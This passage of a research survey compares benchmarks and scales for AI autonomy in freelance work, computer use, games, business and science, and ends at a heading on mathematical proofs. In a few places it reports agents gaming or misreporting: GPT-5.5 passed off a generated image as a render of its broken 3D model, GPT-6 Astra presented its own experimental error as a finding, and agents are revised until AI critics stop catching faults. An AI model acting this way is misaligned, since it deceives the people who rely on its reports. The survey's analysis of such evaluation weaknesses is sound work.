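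Task coverage is a further problem, because most office work isn't software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that also publishes METR's results, tested six leading models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data for many of them. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a week of programming may still be unable to do an hour of some other job.

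## Measuring autonomous action on paid work, computer use and unfamiliar environments

Researchers have tested agents outside programming with freelance commissions, long desktop tasks and puzzle games without instructions. The best scores in 2026 ranged from 15.8% to 99.9%, but the tests measure success so differently that the highest score doesn't necessarily show what agents do best.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

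In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test whether an agent can replace a freelancer on a whole project. They bought most of the projects as samples of past work from professionals on the freelancing website Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200 per project.

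The agent receives the brief and the files and then works alone. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each rates the agent's work as worse than the professional's, as good, or better, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

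Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project with a detailed rubric, but found that work could satisfy it and still fall below professional standards. For instance, a logo might have the right name, colours and file format but be too ugly to use.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems because they rejected almost all the work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work. Also, no second freelancer attempted the projects, so nobody knows how often one professional would match another.

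In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the agents' work to be of poor quality and found parts missing from 35.7%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos and interactive charts.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could grade the rest. If it had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now lists it at 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

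Part of this increase comes from improvements to the harness rather than the models. In the original tests, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer setup with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A separate critic agent also reviews the work, and the first agent revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. These changes make the newer scores a better estimate of what the models can do, but they also make it harder to calculate how fast the models themselves improved.

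The Remote Labor Index is a good test of the "several days" in OpenAI's level 3, because the average project took a professional 28.9 hours, more than three working days, and the agent gets no human help. But Fable 5 fails about five projects in six, so it doesn't reach level 3 across freelance work under any sensible required success rate. It may reach level 3 in particular categories, but each has only about ten projects, so a single success changes a category's rate by roughly ten percentage points.

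Success on a long project doesn't imply success on shorter ones. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer, so METR's time-horizon method doesn't fit this work. Agents fail at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

Even a perfect score would leave much of a freelancer's job untested, because the projects exclude teamwork and conversations with clients, who often change their minds. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

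### Why Epoch's staff tasks produced a higher number

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. For the Epoch Automation Reports, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded the results against a rubric of the standards it expects from employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That is about four times as high as Fable 5's score on freelance projects.

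The 65% is the share of rubric items the agents met, not the share of tasks they completed. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected all of the agents' work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Under the Remote Labor Index's rule, which gives no credit for unacceptable work, the leading agents would have scored about 0%. The kinds of work also differ, but the scoring rule alone is enough to explain Epoch's higher number.

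The 65% figure also doesn't mean that the agents did 65% of the work, because the items they met may have been the easier ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To correct this mistake, a colleague would have to notice it, repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

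The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar gap on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in which agents work from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Its mistakes were probably hard to spot, since stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements and miss details that depended on several sources.

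Epoch's average will also be hard to compare over time. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but if Epoch removes each one that agents master, the average could stay at 65% while agents take over more of the work. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that led Epoch's general index of AI capability in November, were among the models that fell short in Hong's test.

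A rubric score of this kind supports a claim that agents can produce useful drafts for someone who checks them, but a claim that they can work unsupervised also requires the report to give the number of tasks that needed no correction.

### AI judges of delivered work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its evaluators with an AI judge. The judge, also an agent, opened the tested agent's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, then ran it on two newer models.

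| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models (used to set the threshold) | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. With other reasonable thresholds, the factors were about 3 and 2.5. Human evaluators had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge accepted ((17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9).

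The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge's weakness at using software. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model. The 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes, which requires the same skill the agent lacked.

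The critic agent may have added to the problem. If an agent revises its work until an AI reviewer accepts it, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that AI reviewers miss. The Center for AI Safety doesn't test this explanation, but running the judge on work from the same models without the critic would be an easy way to check it.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match), so it could help a developer choose between two versions of an agent. But placing an agent on a level usually requires an absolute success rate, and an error of this size could turn a success rate of one in sixteen into more than one in six. The same caution applies when developers use AI models to rate AI research work.

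### Full and partial credit in computer use

Computer-use tests give an agent a desktop with ordinary programs and check what it does there. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes asking agents in February 2026 to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack, part of a publishing job that usually took him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

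OSWorld 2.0 is a standardized test of such work. Its 108 professional desktop tasks take humans a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and that most tasks require them to carry information between at least two programs or services. Some tasks also require information or permission from a user played by another AI model.

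The test has two scores. Binary accuracy counts only tasks that the agent completes fully, while partial accuracy averages the credit for all tasks, including unfinished ones. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra with partial credit. Because these figures use different scores, they do not show that computer use improved more than threefold, as the following example with five tasks worth ten points each illustrates.

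| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 20% | 72% |
| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Agent A scores 20% on full completion and 72% on partial credit with the same ability. It beats agent B on partial credit, although agent B finishes three times as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6% is compatible, in principle, with any full-completion rate from 0% to 72.6%. Opus 4.8's full-completion rate of 20.6% means that its partial-credit score must be at least 20.6%, and it could be far higher. GPT-6 Astra may well be the better model, but these two scores can't establish that.

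Comparisons that use the same kind of score are more informative. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI compared Astra's score of 72.6% with Claude Opus 5's 70.2%, and said Astra finished desktop tasks in about 47% less time than its predecessor. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists Fable 5.1 at 72.9%, but warns that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely run tests under identical conditions. The difference of 0.3 percentage points between Astra and Fable 5.1 therefore means very little.

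Scores also depend on the tools an agent is given. Most of the main official baselines for OSWorld 2.0 use only the mouse, keyboard and screen, while the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can also use a command line. An agent with a command line can rename 200 files at once instead of clicking on each one, so its score partly measures scripting. That score is relevant if customers will give the agent the same tools, but it isn't evidence that the agent can operate a program that has only buttons and menus.

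The best harness for a model can depend on the scoring rule. *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, from The Executive Brief, reports results for GPT-5.5 in two harnesses on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. The model passed 24.0% of tasks in the first and 23.0% in the second, but its average score was higher in the second (45.8% against 42.8%). In November 2026, OpenAI used the benchmark's partial-credit measure to claim a lead of 5.5 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

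Partial credit is useful for measuring progress when agents complete almost no tasks, but full completion is the better measure of autonomous action, because nobody is there to finish the job. IBTimes UK describes a stricter legal benchmark, whose main measure gives zero to work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A stricter test can also measure consistency, which matters to someone who delegates the same job every week. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts.

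A high full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 would show that an agent can handle desktop jobs of an hour or two without help. It would not show that the agent can work for the "several days" that OpenAI's level requires, and a partial-credit score can't place an agent on that level.

### Games without rules or goals

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out what to do, whereas freelance briefs and desktop tasks come with instructions. Each environment is a visual game on a 64-by-64 grid. The agent doesn't know what its actions do, which object it controls or how to win. It has to experiment to find out, and later levels combine the rules it has discovered into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organizers use for evaluations and 55 for a competition. Keeping most of them private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

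The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines beating the benchmark as matching or exceeding human action efficiency on private games the agent has never seen. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so if a first-time player finishes a level in 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent gets a quarter of the credit ((20/40)²). Later levels also count for more. If a game's five levels have weights of 1 to 5, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck earns 6 of 15 points, or 40%.

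Because of this formula, a score isn't the share of games that an agent wins. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people need (1/1.26² ≈ 0.63), or by playing some levels perfectly and never finishing others. The first agent would be nearly as good as a person at everything in the test, while the second would have serious gaps.

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text and images it can consider at once. A long game can fill that context, and an agent that loses its notes may waste actions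 rediscovering what a button does. Better context management would plausibly save many of those actions, and the quadratic penalty magnifies the effect on the score.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The 99.9% is for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's context features, a combination that performs about as well as people by the benchmark's own definition. This score is relevant to customers whose product includes those features. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing Astra with another company's model in the same harness, but it doesn't measure the model alone, because a shared harness may suit one model better than another.

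The harness also affects scores outside games. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Astra's difference of 37 points is much larger. If a scale requires a score of 80% for some level, whether Astra reaches that level depends on the harness.

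Test conditions can matter as much as the harness. ARC-AGI-3's offline competition gives entrants nine hours and no internet access, so they can't call the large commercial models. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% mostly reflects the difference in resources.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out a goal that nobody has explained, an ability that OpenAI's level 3 leaves out. But a game designer chose the goal, so the agent's discoveries are new only to the agent, and a perfect score isn't evidence of invention at level 4. The games are also short compared with a week's work, and a wasted move costs nobody any money.

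### Running a business

A test of OpenAI's level 5, AI that can do the work of an organization, has to run long enough for early decisions to cause problems later. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold items below cost and gave employees discounts when they pressed for them. Newer models did considerably better in a second phase later that year.

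Profit is harder to inflate than a rubric score, because a clever product idea doesn't make up for selling at a loss. But a profitable office shop would still be weak evidence for level 5. The business was tiny, its customers worked for the company that made the model, and people did the physical work. An organization also has to handle employees, contracts, taxes and competitors, often for years.

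Newer business benchmarks cover more kinds of work but over much shorter periods. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes more than 600 tasks in six business areas, with 47 simulated applications. Zapier, which sells automation software, grades only the data that the agent leaves behind, so an agent gains nothing by claiming to have finished. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score in human resources, 43.33%.

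AutomationBench creates a new company for every task, so an agent that damages the customer records in one task starts the next with clean ones. High scores would support a claim that agents can do an organization's routine jobs one at a time, but they couldn't show that an agent can run the organization, where damaged records would affect later tasks.

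## Levels of autonomy in scientific research

Scales for "AI scientists" mostly rate how much of the research process a system carries out without people, rather than what it discovers. Research is supposed to produce new knowledge, which is harder to check than whether an agent finished an office task or won a game.

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides research into literature review, idea generation, preparing experiments, running them, scientific writing and producing the finished paper. It treats the choice of question as part of idea generation and has no separate stage for analysis. A more useful division for rating autonomy is choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and writing up. But a system that covers more stages isn't necessarily more independent, because it might write a whole paper about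 a question that a person chose.

### Three scales

The simplest scale has three levels: tool, analyst and scientist. It comes from *From Automation to Autonomy* (2025), a survey of language models in science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a roadmap for automated laboratories. In that paper's summary, a tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst works within boundaries that people set, and a scientist forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry on its own.

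At the tool level, an AI system might fit a curve to a chemist's measurements when she asks for one. At the analyst level, it would decide which curves to try, given the measurements and a question. At the scientist level, it would notice that two samples behave oddly and propose an experiment to find out why. The scale is easy to remember, but its top level covers both a system that suggests one testable idea and a system that could run a laboratory for years.

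King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses six levels and makes finer distinctions near the top.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no scientific autonomy | Only the calculations, searches or transformations that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1, task autonomy | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
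| 2, workflow autonomy | Several linked tasks, possibly including proposing hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3, closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a predefined question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4, research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
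| 5, open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and runs extended programmes | Nothing within the discovery process |

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether a person or the system chooses the next question to investigate. Suppose a chemist tells a system to raise the yield of a reaction by changing the temperature and pressure. A level 3 system keeps adjusting those two settings, while a level 4 system might detect that the yield drops with one supplier's reagent and start a separate investigation of impurities.

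Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, instead rate published systems on five points:

- **Initiative:** who selects the problem or the next action?
- **Judgment:** who decides whether a result is new and valid, and whether the evidence is sufficient?
- **Execution:** does the system run tools and experiments without approval of each step?
- **Iteration:** does it revise its hypotheses in response to results?
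- **Accountability:** do the developers disclose the system's logs, its instructions, the random seeds needed to repeat a run, and any human interventions?

The answers determine a system's level, from L0 to L5. An L0 system only assists, and an L1 system can search and write code while a person directs the work. At L2, the system completes one bounded stage alone. At L3, it connects several stages, from idea to report. At L4, it also uses its results to decide its next step. L5 is open-ended research, and Ding and colleagues assign no system to it.

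They also distinguish two kinds of L4 system. In a "mechanical" loop, the next step depends on an internal score, as when a program keeps changing a model until its test score rises. In a "validated" loop, the system uses an outside check to decide whether to revise its hypothesis. CAMEO, a materials-research system that predates language-model agents, has a validated loop because it uses physical measurements to select its next experiment. ChatBattery, which designs battery materials, does not have one because its developers made and tested a material in the laboratory only to confirm the final candidate.

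The autonomy rating includes accountability because, without published logs, a reader has to take the developer's word for the other four answers. Publishing logs doesn't itself make a system any more independent.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The physical work usually limits the pace. In the search for new battery materials, calculating a compound's stability takes hours, while trying to make the compound can take months. The laboratory also has to handle faults such as spilled samples and blocked tubes. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes robust recovery from such faults as still immature.

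*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) describes five levels of laboratory autonomy that parallel those for driving: assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) uses a similar scale, on which a laboratory counts as self-driving from level 3, the first level at which it completes the experimental loop without a person.

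Like the general scales, these scales can place the same system at different levels. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* places A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, at level 4 because it needs minimal human intervention. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large shared facilities, cites A-Lab as a demonstration of level 5. By King's definitions, it would be at level 3, because people set its question and the range of experiments it could run.

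A higher level isn't always a sensible goal for a laboratory. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* describes level 5 as too risky for national facilities, where many groups run very different experiments and a failure is expensive. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent with deliberately limited permissions. After a researcher approves the campaign, the agent interprets results and picks the next measurements, but it can't control the instrument directly or change the limits. In a test on real equipment, it identified the best-performing oxidant for a reaction, and an independent analysis of the data gave the same ranking.

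Language models make it easy to overstate a laboratory's level of autonomy, because they can write a convincing experimental plan without being able to carry it out. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) therefore requires a system to show that it can act, use feedback, recover from failures and stay within its constraints.

### The AI Scientist in peer review

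The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024, works entirely in software. People give the first version a research problem and some starting code, according to *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026). The system then proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the experiments, analyses the results, and produces a complete paper with figures and references. Sakana put the cost at about $15 per paper, according to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). The second version depends less on starting code and searches a tree of possible experiments instead of following a fixed sequence. The system also reviews its own papers, as described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026).

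The AI Scientist's best-known test was at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. With the organizers' agreement, the researchers submitted three AI-generated papers, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* states that no person modified them. Reviewers knew that three of the 43 papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold for human papers. The other two did not reach that threshold.

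This is evidence that the system can produce a passable paper without human editing. But workshops are much less selective than the main conference, and none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Jeff Clune, who helped create the system, and other experts considered the successful paper mediocre, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

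People still set the broad topic, provided the starting material, chose the workshop and decided which manuscripts to submit. The success rate of one in three applies only to those submissions, so it doesn't show how good the system's average paper is. Peer review also tests less than replication, because reviewers don't normally rerun a paper's experiments. The result doesn't extend to other fields, since the system could do research only in computer science, as UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) acknowledges.

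### One system, four ratings

The next table places The AI Scientist on the three scales and on a fourth, from *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which runs from L0 (humans only) to L4 (autonomous AI). The first two placements are inferred from the scales' definitions, and the last two are ratings that Ding and colleagues and *AutoResearch AI* gave the system.

| Scale | Placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
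| Tool, analyst, scientist | Scientist | It proposes hypotheses and tests them |
| King, 0–5 | 3 for the first version, arguably 4 for the second | People set the problem for the first version but only a broad topic for the second |
| Ding and colleagues, L0–L5 | L4, mechanical | Its results determine the next step, but through internal scores and automated review |
| *AutoResearch AI*, L0–L4 | L2 | People still have to judge whether its results are valid |

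The AI Scientist reaches the top of the three-level scale because the only criterion is whether a system produces hypotheses and lines of inquiry. A strict reader could still call it an analyst, since it works on a topic that people gave it. King's scale has two levels above closed-loop research, so the same system is not at the top of it. King doesn't count it as a full AI scientist, a term he reserves for systems that integrate substantial parts of the scientific loop. He finds its insights largely incremental and tightly limited by the code it starts with.

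The sharpest disagreement, between ratings of L4 and L2, arises because the two scales treat human judgment differently. Ding and colleagues credit the system for running a loop, but add "mechanical" to record that no outside check drives it. In *AutoResearch AI*, a system can't rise above L2 until it produces scientifically credible results without routine human verification, however many stages it connects. Both ratings are reasonable, but a developer who quotes "L4" without "mechanical" omits the most important qualification, the lack of an outside check.

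Other systems get similarly inconsistent ratings. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels: computational oracle, automated assistant, autonomous partner and "generative architect". It cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, and Robin, a biology system, as examples of the third level, where AI conducts the entire discovery cycle. But Ding and colleagues report that people approve ChemCrow's individual steps, and King notes that Robin has no fully automated way to run physical experiments.

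Even one scale can be hard to apply consistently. A second rater independently rated ten of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey and agreed with the first rater on the autonomy level of only five. The second rater had read only the abstracts, while the first had read the full papers, so two people who had both read the full papers might agree more often. Still, a one-level difference between two systems means little without the reasons for each rating.

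### Who checks that a result is new

Ding and colleagues found that only 9 of the 24 working systems in their survey (38%) report any method of verifying novelty, whereas 20 have published code. The methods include automated literature searches, comparisons with a map of existing research, and human review. The novelty figure is approximate because the two raters agreed on whether a system reported such a method for only six of the ten systems they both examined.

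For the other 15 systems, readers can't tell whether or how anyone checked that the results were new, though some may well be. On the published evidence, then, saying that one of these systems works at the level of a scientist means only that it performs a scientist's tasks.

Even when people judge novelty, their ratings of untested ideas are weak evidence. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts who didn't know the source of each idea rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up that carried out the ideas, those rated highly novel did not hold up.

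The meaning of "new" also matters. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, a correction to a prominent materials-discovery result stated that the "novel" compounds were new to the platform that predicted them, not to science. It also removed a compound that had been in the training data. A robot could have made all of those compounds without help, so the correction would not change its autonomy rating.

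Ding and colleagues also looked for an outside check on the systems' conclusions. Of the nine systems that reached L4, only CAMEO had a validated loop. Seven had mechanical loops, and the only evidence of a loop in the ninth was its developers' claim. None of the L4 systems that use language models had a loop in which an independent check decided what to investigate next.

### Autonomy and merit

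King warns that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. AlphaFold 2, for example, did important work by making predicted structures available for more than 200 million proteins, but it would be at level 1 at most because people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. The AI Scientist is at least two levels higher, but its best-known product is a mediocre workshop paper.

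Scales measure human intervention partly because it is easier to establish than scientific significance. As soon as a project ends, anyone with a complete log can see who chose the question and who approved each experiment, long before experts agree on the project's significance. King therefore recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, significance and risk.

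The top levels of both scales depend on the merit of the work as well as the system's autonomy. King's level 5 requires a system to identify "important" problems, which is a judgment of merit. Wei and colleagues' highest level requires AI to invent new instruments, methods or conceptual frameworks, and they suggest a Nobel-worthy discovery as a possible benchmark. A system that worked for years without help but found nothing of interest would be autonomous, but it would not meet these definitions. Deciding whether a system has invented something requires other tests, and mathematics needs its own way of grading results.

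### The case against autonomous AI scientists

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that today's systems are useful collaborators but unsuited to doing natural science alone. They think the obstacles come from how developers train and use language models, so larger models and better harnesses won't remove them.

One obstacle to greater autonomy is choosing the problem. Machine-learning methods need a number to optimize, which favours questions with plenty of data and an easy measure of success. A system that designs battery electrolytes can search for high conductivity, but people have to decide whether conductivity, manufacturing or recycling is the bottleneck. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while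 AI adoption shrank the range of topics under study by 4.6%. This narrowing occurred among human scientists and may not carry over to a system that chooses its own questions.

Another serious problem is that researchers rarely write down some of what they know, such as which published recipe needs an unmentioned adjustment or which materials several laboratories have quietly abandoned. Published papers mostly report successes, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. In one of Bisht and colleagues' own examples, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed experiments did better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. This suggests that better records could supply part of the missing knowledge.

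They also argue that training models to give answers people prefer narrows the range of ideas. To test this, they gave 12 models from four companies recent papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, materials hypotheses from different companies' models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. The biology figures were 0.69 and 0.76. The effective number of distinct ideas in ten materials hypotheses was 2.9 when they came from one model and only 3.6 when they came from ten.

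This is good evidence that asking several models adds little variety, but weaker evidence about the cause. The models had all read the same paper before answering and probably share much of their training data, and either could make their hypotheses similar.

The last obstacle is testing. Most scientific benchmarks test a single prediction, while researchers in a real investigation must change course as results come in. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. In that study, the underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success and the harness only 1.5%. This difference supports their doubts about harnesses but also suggests that better models could help a great deal.

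King gives the strongest reply, arguing that AI can already perform each component of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. His main example is Adam, a robot he helped build for research on yeast genes. Adam kept a set of competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. It shows that a machine can revise its beliefs in response to physical experiments, an ability that Bisht and colleagues find missing in current agents.

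But Adam worked in a narrow field that people had described for it in formal logic, and it didn't use a language model. It therefore shows that machines can complete the loop, but doesn't show whether today's agents are well designed for it. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. King wants future systems to combine language models with logic and explicit probabilities, and Bisht and colleagues similarly recommend that a system keep a lasting record of its beliefs and update it after each experiment.

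Newer systems have produced hypotheses that laboratories later confirmed, including designs for antibody fragments that bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call these genuine advances, but note that people selected the problems and ran the physical experiments in every case. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case in which an agent had made a genuinely novel discovery and confirmed it experimentally from end to end. King's description of Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously seems to contradict this. The two claims probably differ on whether "end to end" includes choosing the field and the question, which people did for Adam.

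Bisht and colleagues don't extend their argument to mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof within seconds and report exactly where it fails.

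## Grading mathematical results by novelty, importance and human contribution

Mathematics is the clearest field in which to judge whether an AI system has discovered anything, because a correct proof settles a question for good and can be checked without a laboratory. Some results are easy to check even without a proof. In August 2026, three mathematicians who had help from Claude announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists among recent AI results. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and 668 had been the smallest unresolved size since 2005. An ordinary computer can check the new grid in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

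The check doesn't measure how much the result matters, or how much of the work Claude did. Claude may have written a search program that the mathematicians designed, or it may have had the main idea. Novelty has also been harder to establish than correctness.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and readers can disagree about whether a step needs more detail. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written proof that five mathematicians graded. (This is Tony Feng, not the Feng behind the scale of user roles.) Four accepted the proof. The fifth rejected it because an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without working through them. They still disagreed after debating it.

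Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes this kind of disagreement. A person or an AI system writes both the statement and the proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, the proof either compiles or it doesn't, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a further safeguard, a program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement that the testers supplied and uses only permitted axioms. An AI system therefore can't pass by proving something easier or by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

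The guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean. Suppose a conjecture concerns all sufficiently large numbers, but the Lean version omits "sufficiently large". An AI system that finds a counterexample at 2 has disproved the Lean version without settling the conjecture, and the kernel will accept its proof. A mathematician therefore has to compare the two statements, and even a faithful translation may not capture the question that was intended. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia once solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Paul Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then pointed out that his wording was flawed and that he had meant to ask something else.

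A missing Lean proof is weak evidence against a result, because even a short proof can require a very long formalization. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Erdős problem, in an 18-page argument. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet include.

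### Google DeepMind's two grades

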